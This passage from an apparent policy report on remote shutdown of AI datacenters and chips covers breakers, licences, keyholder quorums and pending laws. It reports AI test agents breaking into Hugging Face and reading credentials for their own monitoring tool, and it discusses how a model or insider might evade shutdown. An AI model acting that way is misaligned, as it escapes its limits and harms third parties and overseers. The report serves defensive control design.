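An insider, a hacker or an AI model that has taken over the servers may also control the accounts and networks that operators would use to shut the site down. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", the most sensitive class of system, and isolating it. This makes a takeover less likely, but operators still need a way to trip the breakers if that network has already been compromised.

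Faults can also disable both paths at once. During Meta's 2021 outage, the company's backup network for reaching its equipment failed along with the main one. A shutdown system should therefore have its own login accounts, power supply and connection to the outside, and preferably a second connection by another route.

Attackers may target the shutdown equipment. In 2017, hackers reached the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which were designed to shut the plant down in an emergency. Staff had left a physical key on the controllers in the position that allowed reprogramming over the network. A datacenter's shutdown receiver should have a similar key, and a guard or inspector should check its position regularly.

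The SL5 draft bans external connections to the protected network, but a remote shutdown is still possible. The receiver can be in an electrical room outside the Red Zone, where it opens breakers without exchanging any data with the servers. The draft's two-person rule doesn't cover that room, so the owner has to extend the rule to it. Otherwise, one electrician could disable the shutdown switch alone.

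Proof that the machines have stopped should also come from outside the servers, since altered firmware can send a false confirmation. Electricity meters are better evidence, because a running accelerator has to draw power. But a meter for the whole building may be too coarse to reveal a single running rack. A rack of 72 accelerators draws around 120 kilowatts, while the management controllers of 12,500 switched-off servers would together draw 250 kilowatts, assuming 20 watts each. Each rack therefore needs its own meter.

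The meters' readings have to leave the site, which creates a small outgoing channel. If each of the roughly 700 racks in a building reports only "on" or "off" once a minute, the channel carries about 700 bits a minute, far too little to copy a model.

### Stopping on command or on silence

A site can be designed to shut down either when it receives an order or when it stops receiving regular approval. Electricians already have hardware for both designs. A shunt trip opens a breaker when it receives a voltage, and an undervoltage release opens one when its voltage disappears. If someone cuts the control wire, the shunt trip can no longer receive the order, but the undervoltage release opens the breaker immediately.

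People outside the site could send it a signed approval every ten minutes, and a timer at the site would stop the computers when the latest approval expired. (Individual chips could require similar permission, as the next section explains.) A short validity period stops a rogue site quickly, but it also means that brief network faults can shut the site down. The table assumes that the approval line fails four times a year and that the lengths of these outages are exponentially distributed, with a mean of 30 minutes. An outage stops the site if it outlasts the time left on the latest approval when the outage begins, which is at least the validity period minus ten minutes.

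| Each approval is valid for | Longest the site runs after the last approval | False stops per year, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.4 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 0.8 |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 0.002 |

The figure for four hours is too optimistic, because a digger can cut a cable and leave the line out of service for a day. A second line on another route would prevent most of these false stops.

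The two designs are vulnerable to different people. An insider who wants the computers to keep running can defeat a stop-on-command system by cutting its line, but has to forge approvals or tamper with the timer to defeat a stop-on-silence system. A saboteur, however, could shut down a site that uses stop-on-silence just by cutting a cable.

An owner can use both methods, with an explicit order opening the breakers and a lapse in approval triggering slower, milder steps. After an hour without approval, the site could cut its external data connections and refuse new jobs. After a day, it could save checkpoints and power off. A saboteur who cut the line would then cause limited loss at first, leaving staff time to repair the line, and an insider who blocked it could delay the shutdown by a day at most.

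Stop-on-silence has another weakness. It doesn't help while the people who send the approvals believe that everything is fine.

### Copies at other sites

Shutting down one building stops a model only if the model isn't running anywhere else. Services with many users are built to survive the loss of a site. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* describes how traffic can move to another region, backup systems can start and queued tasks can continue. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, may also have launched jobs or changed records on other computers before its own server lost power.

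Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so, as Colgan and colleagues note, the sites that could run one are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could train it. Even when the owner knows every site where a model is running, the chance of shutting them all down falls as their number grows. If a model runs at five sites and each shutdown has an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that all five work is about 77%.

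Thinh Nguyen, a law professor quoted by the Arizona Daily Star, points out that the short program that directs an agent can switch to another company's model if its usual one becomes unavailable.

A shutdown order for a dangerous model should therefore name the model as well as the building. The owner needs a current list of every running copy and every stored checkpoint, and staff should disable automatic failover before shutting anything down. The earlier advice to keep checkpoints at a second secure site still holds, but the decryption key should stay off the machines there until someone approves its use. These measures won't stop someone from running a stolen copy.

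### How fast OpenAI stopped its agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. We can use the dates to ask whether it took longer to notice the problem or to stop the machines. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which gives times in UTC.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
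| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that they don't need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Staff find that someone has taken over a server the agents use. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
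| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises another alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack, and blocks the test from running at all |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the main model's family |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
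| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more checkpoint from the same family |

OpenAI took much longer to detect the break-in than to begin stopping the test that caused it. The agents obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, more than eight days before the alert that led OpenAI to act. Staff began stopping the test five and a half hours after that alert. Even an instant shutdown on 19 July would have come six days after the break-in ended. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told that Hugging Face had already done so.

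But "detection" includes both the delay in noticing a problem and the delay in deciding to act on it. In June, the delay was in the decision. OpenAI had an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and staff decided that it didn't justify a stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. A stop on 27 June might have prevented the attack, but only if OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses before restarting. The restart in July was a separate failure, since the agents were on the internet a day after the tests resumed.

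Finding everything to stop was also slow. Staff took about four days from the alert on 19 July to report the whole model family shut down, and another six to find the last checkpoint. One advantage of cutting power to a whole building is that staff don't need a list of the copies in it.

During the five and a half hours on 19 July, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool. An attacker with those credentials might be able to interfere with the alerts or with a shutdown that used the same systems.

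The evidence doesn't show how fast the switch was, because OpenAI gives the time at which staff began stopping the test but not when the last job ended. The account of this phase is also OpenAI's own, though the company hired outside advisers to validate its main findings. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to review only the events of 7 to 13 July. Staff stopped software rather than cutting a building's power, so the incident provides little evidence about breakers. It does suggest that an owner should set up alerts, clear authority to act on them and a list of running models before paying for a faster switch.

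### What the standards require

Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has no control for remote shutdown or for emergency power-off. The closest requirement is the "emergency shutoff" control in NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue the draft builds on. It requires a way to cut power in an emergency, switches that authorised staff can reach, and protection against unauthorised use. Later versions of the draft will probably include this control, because they are due to incorporate existing high-security baselines. But the control describes a local switch and doesn't cover shutdown orders from elsewhere, proof that computation has stopped or copies at other sites.

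No other security standard for AI datacenters appears to specify a complete remote shutdown either. A draft NIST analysis by Guo and Tomlinson leaves out power and cooling, so it covers only part of the equipment a shutdown would use.

Legislation may eventually require a way to shut systems down. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in late July 2026, as a way to make developers throttle, suspend or shut down dangerous systems. The bill had stalled by September, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and include too little on how to stop it. For now, datacenter owners have to write their own shutdown specifications and tests.

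### A shutdown drill

A drill should test people as well as breakers. Someone outside the operations team sends a realistic alert, and observers record the time at each stage until the site has restarted. The limits below are examples, and the owner should set its own before the drill so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result.

| Stage | What to measure | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
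| Decision | Time from the alert until someone with authority orders or refuses a stop | More than 15 minutes, or nobody with authority can be reached |
| Command | Time until the site accepts the order, tested separately on the main and backup paths | More than 1 minute on either path, or the site accepts a forged or old order |
| Stop | Time until every rack's meter falls to its standby level | Any rack still running after 10 minutes |
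| Proof | Time until someone off site confirms the stop from the meters | More than 5 minutes, or the confirmation relies on the servers' own reports |
| Restart | Whether any machine or job starts before the release order | Any automatic restart, at this site or another |

The owner can test the decision stage every month because no machine has to stop. Some tests should be at night and at weekends. OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on a Saturday or Sunday, and the last arrived just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco.

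Stopping machines loses computing time, so those tests have to be less frequent. A reasonable schedule is one randomly chosen rack a month, one hall a quarter and a whole building once a year, with the larger tests done during maintenance. The owner should also test each building before it opens, when a shutdown interrupts nobody. The batteries and generators must be connected and ready to take over, or the test will miss the most likely reason a building would stay on.

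Testing single racks can't replace the annual whole-building test. Suppose an insider has altered seven of a building's 700 racks so that they ignore the shutdown command. Testing twelve different racks, chosen at random over a year, has only about an 11% chance of including at least one of the seven. A whole-building test would reveal all seven, unless the insider knows the date and restores them beforehand. Technicians should therefore get only the notice they need for safety.

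At least once a year, a tester with an ordinary technician's badge should try to defeat the shutdown, for example by unplugging the receiver or wiring around a breaker on a test circuit. If one person can do this without setting off an alarm, the site fails the test, even if every rack stopped on time in the last drill.

If a rack keeps running after a shutdown command during a drill, its controller may be faulty, or someone may have tampered with the rack. Staff should cut its power at the breaker, leave its seals intact and have a different team inspect it before anyone repairs it. The owner should then repeat the drill for that hall, because replacing one controller doesn't prove that the others will respond to the next command.

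## Shutdown controls built into chips

Circuit breakers can shut down a rack only if someone honest controls the electrical room, and they can't shut down a stolen server. Some researchers therefore want the accelerator itself to require permission to run. Each permission would allow a set amount of work, after which the accelerator would stop, wherever it was, unless it received another.

Like the building, the chip can be designed to shut down when its permission to run is not renewed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that expiring permission is the only reliable remote off-switch, because the chip's owner controls what reaches it and could block a stop signal.

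### How a licence works

The simplest detailed design comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. It needs only new firmware, provided that the chip already has some common security features. The permission is a licence, a small signed file, and the process has five steps:

1. The owner sends the issuer, such as a regulator, the identity numbers of its chips.
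2. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence for each chip. The licence contains the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance, measured in ticks of the chip's clock.
3. The chip checks the signature and the identity, and checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
4. The chip permanently records the number, adds the allowance to a meter and counts down as it runs.
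5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another stored licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute until someone supplies one.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ ticks. At 1.7 billion ticks a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, that lasts about a week.

The chip checks, counts and halts without any connection. The owner must contact the issuer to get a licence, but can email the request from an office and carry the licences into the hall on a drive. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes licensing as a worldwide "pause button" for AI, describes this as a major advantage because licensing can then cover sites with no internet connection.

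The record of used licences must be irreversible, or an owner could reuse one licence forever. Petrie suggests keeping this record in tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare, and each new licence number uses up at least one. If a chip has 100 fuses and a five-year life, each licence would have to last at least 18 days on average. Restarts use up fuses faster because the chip loses whatever remains of its licence when it powers off. A chip with 100 fuses that restarted every week would run out in less than two years.

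The chip can instead generate a random number and accept only a licence signed for that number. This saves fuses, but the chip must send out a request before each renewal. Owners also can't store licences for use after a power cut, because each restart produces a new random number.

An owner who expects to be refused more licences could stockpile them, or leave chips idle to save their allowance. Before issuing more, the issuer can require signed evidence from each chip that it has used its earlier licences. A secure clock that enforces an expiry date would also prevent hoarding, but it needs its own protected power supply.

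O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that runs at reduced capacity after its licence expires instead of stopping completely, for instance by slowing transfers to memory. They also list other quantities that could be metered, such as energy or arithmetic operations. Slowing a chip disrupts an honest owner less than stopping it, but a slow chip may still be able to run a dangerous model.

These controls don't provide a fast emergency stop. If chips have week-long licences with expiry times spread evenly over the week, half of them will still be running three and a half days after the issuer stops renewing. A licensed chip will also run a stolen model just as it would an approved one.

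### What exists and what needs new silicon

Parts of the technology are already on sale. Through Intel On Demand, customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of their processors. In 2021 Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards, and then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one of them. Public documents suggest that the H100 has the firmware checks that Petrie's design needs, but they don't show how many spare fuses it has.

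No maker of frontier accelerators is publicly known to offer licences that can stop the whole chip. The time estimates in the table are the designers' own. All the designs depend to some extent on manufacturers or datacenter operators cooperating.

| Design | What it adds | Time estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence in firmware | A signed firmware update | 3 months for a prototype, 6 for a robust version, up to 12 to deploy | Physical attacks on the firmware check |
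| Guarantee processor, retrofitted | A new or reprogrammed part, such as a network card, and an enclosure | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy | Easier to separate from the accelerator |
| Guarantee processor, built in | New circuits on the accelerator or its board | 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips in frontier work | Needs the chip maker's help and new hardware |
| Embedded off-switches | Thousands of small licence checks throughout the chip | "Years", with no total given | Nobody can patch a flaw in the circuits |

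Petrie and Aarne would have the guarantee processor, the extra processor in the sealed enclosure described earlier, block the accelerator if the licence has run out or the firmware is older than the licence allows. An owner therefore couldn't avoid a new rule by never installing the update, but could ignore the update for three months if licences last that long. The enclosure's tamper response stays separate from this processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely.

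The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years includes 1 to 4 years to change all the leading chip designs, and the rest is the time for the new chips to displace the old ones. The estimated period begins when a manufacturer starts work, so if work started in January 2027, it would end between September 2030 and late 2034. The paper's goal was to have these systems ready by 2027, in time for the current wave of datacenter construction. Only a firmware or retrofitted version could come close to that date.

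### Thousands of locks on one chip

If a chip relies on a single firmware check, an attacker may be able to load altered firmware and disturb the chip's voltage as it checks the signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of separate licence checks, each controlling a small but essential piece of the chip's work, such as an addition or the routing of data. An attacker would have to defeat most of these checks without damaging the circuits around them.

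Each check takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand checks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. When the chip powers on, each check starts with an allowance of zero, then generates its own random number for the issuer to sign.

These requests conflict with the limits on outgoing data. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, presumably for each chip at each renewal. If 100,000 chips renewed daily, they would send out a gigabyte a day, enough to occupy a 1-megabit exit for more than two hours. Because encrypted data looks just like random numbers, an insider who could replace all the numbers with encrypted pieces of a model compressed to 125 gigabytes would get it out in 125 days. The chips whose requests the insider replaced would lose their licences and stop, which should reveal the theft, but only if someone investigates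 why. Weekly renewal would cut the traffic to a seventh.

The design's thousands of locks also may not stop someone from using a small number of stolen chips. Petrie's goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, about the scale of a large training run, but running a finished model may take only a single rack. An insider with skilled help might be able to unlock a rack's chips one by one, although modifying even one would require expensive equipment.

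### Location reporting and hidden switches

People often confuse licences, location reports and secret switches in public debate. A location report shows where a chip is but doesn't stop it from running. In the usual method, the chip signs a random number, as in attestation, and a server at a known place times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down the location, but indirect routes and congestion usually limit the precision to a country.

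An owner who delays the replies only makes the chip's location less certain. O'Gara and colleagues consider unusually fast private lines a greater risk, because they can make it seem closer to the server than it is. Someone who extracts the chip's signing key can also put it in another device at the approved address.

Location checks are meant to catch smuggling across borders, so an accelerator stolen in Abilene and running in Dallas would pass a country-level check. Machines in a Weight Enclave couldn't respond to the location-check server because the enclave has no outside connections.

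A location check becomes an off-switch if the chip is built to run only after getting an answer from an approved server. Whoever operates the server can then stop a chip by not replying. Anonymous requests would make it harder for the operator to single out one owner, and chips could accept answers from servers run by several countries.

A hidden remote-disable function would stop the chip on receiving a secret command. The owner wouldn't know who held the key and couldn't include the function in a drill. With a licence system, the owner knows about the control and can plan for its failure.

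### US bills and Nvidia's own software

The US Congress is close to requiring location checks, but the main bill would not require a kill switch. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make chip makers track advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips themselves as possible methods.

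By November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the act with lawmakers but not endorsed it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final package. Congress had not yet passed the package, though it has passed an annual defence bill every year for half a century.

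People disagree about whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's private reaction had been "yeah, of course we can do this", but said the company never put this in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is practical, so his account is weak evidence by itself.

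Nvidia's later actions partly support him. The Standard reports that the company said it would require certain cloud providers outside the US to use its location-tracking technology for chips. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) names Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software as part of the same debate. None of these reports describes a way to switch chips off. An owner in Texas worried about insiders would therefore gain little from the act, which mainly concerns exported chips.

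### The dispute over kill switches

Supporters of licensing want a control that still works when the people at the site can't be trusted. An insider can rewire a breaker or unplug the management network, but neither act gives a chip a valid licence. Stolen accelerators would also lose most of their value once their licences ran out. A government could halt the largest training runs without sending anyone to the building.

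Nvidia rejected built-in shutdown controls in August 2025. "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," the company wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It noted that its chips are used in medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as AI datacenters. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, Nvidia called such controls "permanent flaws" and a gift to hackers. An attacker who learned to operate a switch built into every chip could use it against all of Nvidia's customers.

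The statement came days after China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia. The regulator claimed that US experts had revealed tracking and remote-shutdown functions in the company's chips, and questioned it about the H20, a model made for the Chinese market. The regulator doesn't appear to have published technical evidence. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes the statement to David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer. Nvidia had sales in China to protect, but that doesn't make the security argument wrong.

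Part of that argument concerns switches that work "without user knowledge and consent", a description that doesn't fit a published licence system the owner has agreed to. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* reports that Nvidia prefers software features that users control. These suit an owner who trusts the site's administrators, but are much less help when an administrator is the attacker.

Nvidia's firmware-signing key already poses a similar risk, since a thief could use it to sign an update that disables accelerators. A licence system adds the risk that chips could stop working because nobody renewed their licences.

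### Could one failure stop every chip?

A stolen licence-signing key would mainly let chips run without approval. But Petrie's firmware design, as described, might also let a thief disable them. The thief could sign a licence with the highest possible number, and a chip that accepted it would reject every later licence as old. The firmware could prevent this by accepting only the next few numbers in the sequence.

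If the issuer lost its key or stopped responding, every chip would stop when its licence ran out. A faulty firmware update could stop chips much sooner. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start normally, and technicians had to repair them by hand.

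Those computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines. A firmware fault in one popular accelerator could affect a much larger share of the world's frontier AI computing, because few designs are in use. Abilene will have about 400,000 GPUs when complete, in 100,000 servers of four GPUs each. If each server needed 15 minutes of manual work, 100 technicians working eight hours a day would take about a month, or about two months under a two-person rule.

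The designs' authors propose several safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it helps with | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Several keyholders must sign | One thief or corrupt official can't issue a licence or update | They may all approve the same faulty update, or too many may lose their keys |
| Backup keys in several places | A fire or a saboteur can't easily destroy every copy | Each copy is another target for theft |
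| Separate keys for customers or batches of chips | A stolen or lost key affects only one group | All the groups may run the same faulty firmware |
| Licences that last for days | Staff have time to repair the issuer's systems | A dangerous site can keep running for the same time |
| Open designs | Outsiders can look for flaws and hidden functions | Someone still has to check that the chips match the design |
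| A basic mode that nobody can revoke | Some work continues without a licence | Nobody can reliably force owners to fix a flaw in that mode |

Separate keys are harder to arrange in the embedded design. Petrie wants the public key that checks licences built into the chip's permanent circuitry so that nobody can change it. As a result, the manufacturer couldn't replace it even if a thief copied the matching private key. Chips made from the same production template would also share the key, so giving each customer a different one would need extra templates or programmable fuses.

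Longer licences let an honest owner keep working when the issuer can't be reached, but they give a dangerous owner about as much extra time. If chips renew a seven-day licence every day, they can run for about six days without the issuer, and a site that has lost its approval can run for up to seven. In the embedded design, longer licences don't help after a power cut, because every chip restarts with an allowance of zero. The issuer would then have to approve a whole campus before work could resume, possibly while the same emergency had also cut communications.

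Open designs would answer some of China's concerns. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of chips and comparing them with the design to check that the factory added nothing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that two rival blocs each build a security processor to the same specification, with all data passing through both. A backdoor in one would then be less useful, but either processor might be able to stop the chip. Petrie and Aarne raise this risk of sabotage and suggest using three processors that vote.

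Manufacturers can also release updates in stages, starting with perhaps 1% of machines and waiting a day before continuing. This would catch a fault that appears at once, as CrowdStrike's did, but not one that appears months later, for example when a counter overflows on every chip at about the same time.

Nvidia's objection is therefore strongest against a compulsory system that puts the same keys and firmware in every chip. It is weaker when an owner issues licences only for its own most sensitive racks, from an office that the site's staff don't control. A lost key would stop only those racks, although a bug in the manufacturer's firmware could still affect every customer. Until a manufacturer offers such a product, an owner can spend the money on separately controlled breakers, which also stop a rack much faster than an expiring licence does.

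## Who may order a shutdown and how orders are authenticated

Whoever controls the shutdown keys can stop a campus worth tens of billions of dollars. The shutdown must work whenever someone with authority needs it, and never at any other time. These aims conflict because an extra approver makes misuse harder but may be unreachable in an emergency. A switch that one person can operate is fast, but it is also easy to hijack.

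### The nuclear precedent

Designers of nuclear weapons have faced the same conflict for decades, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never" dilemma. The US protects its weapons with coded locks and requires two officers to turn their launch keys together. In a Minuteman missile field, a second crew at another site normally has to do the same. Crews check an order by comparing its codes with codes sealed in their safe.

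Each of these steps can also delay a genuine order. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said the Air Force had for years set the Minuteman locks to eight zeros so that nobody would lack the code in a war. The Air Force has denied this.

The two-officer rule covers how crews carry out a launch order, but a US president can give that order alone. In 1973 Harold Hering, a major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. A datacenter has the same problem, because a valid signature shows who approved a shutdown but not whether they had a good reason.

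A mistaken shutdown is expensive, but staff can usually restart the machines, whereas nobody can recall a launched missile. A datacenter can therefore accept a somewhat higher risk of misuse than a missile system can, in return for a more reliable shutdown switch.

### How many keyholders should have to agree

A quorum is the number of keyholders, k out of n, who must approve an order before it takes effect. Suppose a site has five keyholders. Each has a 90% chance of being reachable in time and a 1% chance of being corrupt, all independently. These figures are assumptions, though drills can measure the first one. Under a three-of-five rule, the chance of reaching enough people is

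10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 99.1%.

The chance that at least three are corrupt comes from the same formula, with 0.01 in place of 0.9 and 0.99 in place of 0.1.

| Approvals needed | Enough keyholders reachable | Enough corrupt keyholders to misuse it | Refusals needed to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 4.9% | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 0.1% | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.001% | 3 |
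| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | Under 0.00001% | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | Under 0.00001% | 1 |

Requiring three of the five keyholders to approve a shutdown looks like the best compromise. Requiring all five would almost eliminate misuse, but the shutdown would fail in two out of five emergencies, and any one keyholder could block it by refusing.

The weak assumption is again that keyholders are independent of one another. If one state is recruiting, with the same odds as in the earlier custodian example, each keyholder's risk is still 1%, but the chance that at least three of the five are corrupt rises from 0.001% to about 0.3%. Keyholders can also all become unreachable at once. If the phone network is down in one emergency out of 50, the chance of reaching at least three falls from 99.1% to about 97%. Keyholders should therefore work for different employers, live in different places and have two ways to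 receive an alert.

The quorum can also depend on the action. An owner could let one duty officer pause jobs or cut the external network for an hour, and require three of five keyholders to open the breakers. A second pause on the same day should need another approver, or one corrupt officer could keep the site down an hour at a time. Restarting after a security shutdown should also take three approvals, since there is less urgency by then.

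### Splitting a key or counting signatures

The split key described earlier works only if both custodians take part. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that lets any three of five people rebuild a key while any two learn nothing about it. It works because three points determine a parabola.

Suppose the key is 7. Software picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and forms f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x². The five keyholders receive f(1) = 12, f(2) = 21, f(3) = 34, f(4) = 51 and f(5) = 72. Any three of them can work back to f(0), which is the key. For the first three, f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 36 − 63 + 34 = 7. Two points don't settle the matter, because parabolas through them can have any value at zero. (Real systems use far larger numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that the size of a share reveals nothing.)

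As with the two-part key, someone who controls the computer that rebuilds the key can copy it. Separate signatures avoid this and are probably the better choice for a shutdown. Each keyholder has a signing key in a hardware token, and the receiver in the electrical room stores the five matching public keys. The receiver opens the breakers after three keyholders have signed exactly the same order, and the log then shows who approved it. Changing the list of public keys should require the same quorum as a shutdown, plus the receiver's physical key.

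Quorums can also fail for mundane reasons. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names, needs three of seven keyholders present when it signs the keys that protect that system. In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe delayed the signing by several days. A shutdown can't wait that long, so the owner should keep spare tokens in a second location.

### Forged, repeated and coerced orders

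A signature stops an outsider from forging an order, but an attacker can record a genuine one, perhaps from a drill, and send it again. Each order should therefore name the site, the machines and the action, and carry a serial number and an expiry time. The receiver rejects any number it has already accepted, as in the chip licence scheme. The expiry time stops an attacker who intercepts an order from releasing it weeks later, provided nobody can reset the receiver's clock.

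An attacker may find it easier to impersonate a person than to forge a signature. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes. A familiar voice or face shouldn't be enough to authorise a shutdown. A call can alert the keyholders, but they should call back on a number they already have and sign the order with their own tokens.

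The keyholders may also sign a valid order because someone has deceived them about the emergency. On 13 January 2018 a worker at Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent the public a missile warning. The agency took 38 minutes to correct it. The worker had the authority to send the alert, so authentication could not have prevented the mistake. Hawaii then required two people to approve an alert, but a second person helps only if they check the evidence independently. At a datacenter, at least one keyholder should check a separate source, such as the network counters at the site's exit.

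Coercion is harder to detect because the keyholder and the token are both genuine. A token can have a second PIN for use under threat. This PIN appears to work normally, but the receiver doesn't count the approval and silently alerts the other keyholders. The owner should also keep the keyholders' names private and avoid having three of them in the same office or on the same flight.

### Who should hold the power

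No single organisation has both the knowledge to judge an emergency and a reason to use the power only when it should.

| Who could give the order | What they know best | How they might misuse the power |
|---|---|---|
| Site operator (Crusoe at Abilene) | Power, cooling and who is in the building | Stop a tenant during a dispute over rent |
| Cloud owner (Oracle) | Which machines are running and how much data leaves them | Stop a customer that competes with its own services |
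| Developer (OpenAI) | What the model can do and where its copies are | Keep a dangerous model running to protect revenue or a research lead |
| Regulator | Incidents at several companies | Stop too readily, because the public blames it for disasters more than for lost service |
| Minister | Intelligence and the effect on the whole country | Silence critics, favour a rival or threaten a company in private |

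The developer is usually best placed to act first, because it can tell a dangerous model from a harmless fault. But on 27 June, OpenAI's staff decided that an alert didn't justify stopping a test, and the test's agents later attacked Hugging Face. Someone outside the developer therefore needs the power to order a shutdown if the developer refuses.

One arrangement gives two of the five keys to the developer and one each to the cloud owner, the site operator and an independent monitor. Any three approvals then involve at least two organisations, and the developer can't block a shutdown alone. The companies would have to write this into their contracts, including who pays if the keyholders are wrong.

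Governments could divide the work too. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports a proposal from a committee of British MPs. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, the UK's AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would be able to pause risky training or suspend services. This would keep ministers out of individual cases and reduce the temptation to misuse the power.

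Government officials should send a legal order to the company, which checks it and then uses its own keys to shut down the site. This is safer than giving the government a key that opens the breakers directly. If one government key worked at every site in a country, a thief who copied it could shut them all down. If the company refuses the order, officials can fine it or go to the building.

### The UK amendments

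Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the rules that protect essential services from cyberattacks. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, proposed a clause under which regulations "may confer on the Secretary of State powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems they use or deploy. Eleven other MPs from several parties supported it. The minister would need "reasonable grounds to believe" three things:

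1. A relevant network or information system has suffered a security or operational compromise.
2. The use or operation of an AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The regulations would also have to require datacenter operators to install shutdown equipment, set up secure channels for the minister's orders, hold regular exercises and complete a review before restarting. These requirements cover much of the shutdown system described earlier, but the clause doesn't specify how a site should check that an order is genuine.

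The clause would cover fewer emergencies than its supporters suggest. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes Andrea Miotti, founder of ControlAI, as saying it would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on UK soil. ControlAI campaigns for stricter AI rules and worked with Sobel on the amendment, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. But the minister couldn't act until a network had been compromised, and the AI responsible would have to be available to many people in the UK or to essential services. A model that a developer used only internally wouldn't count.

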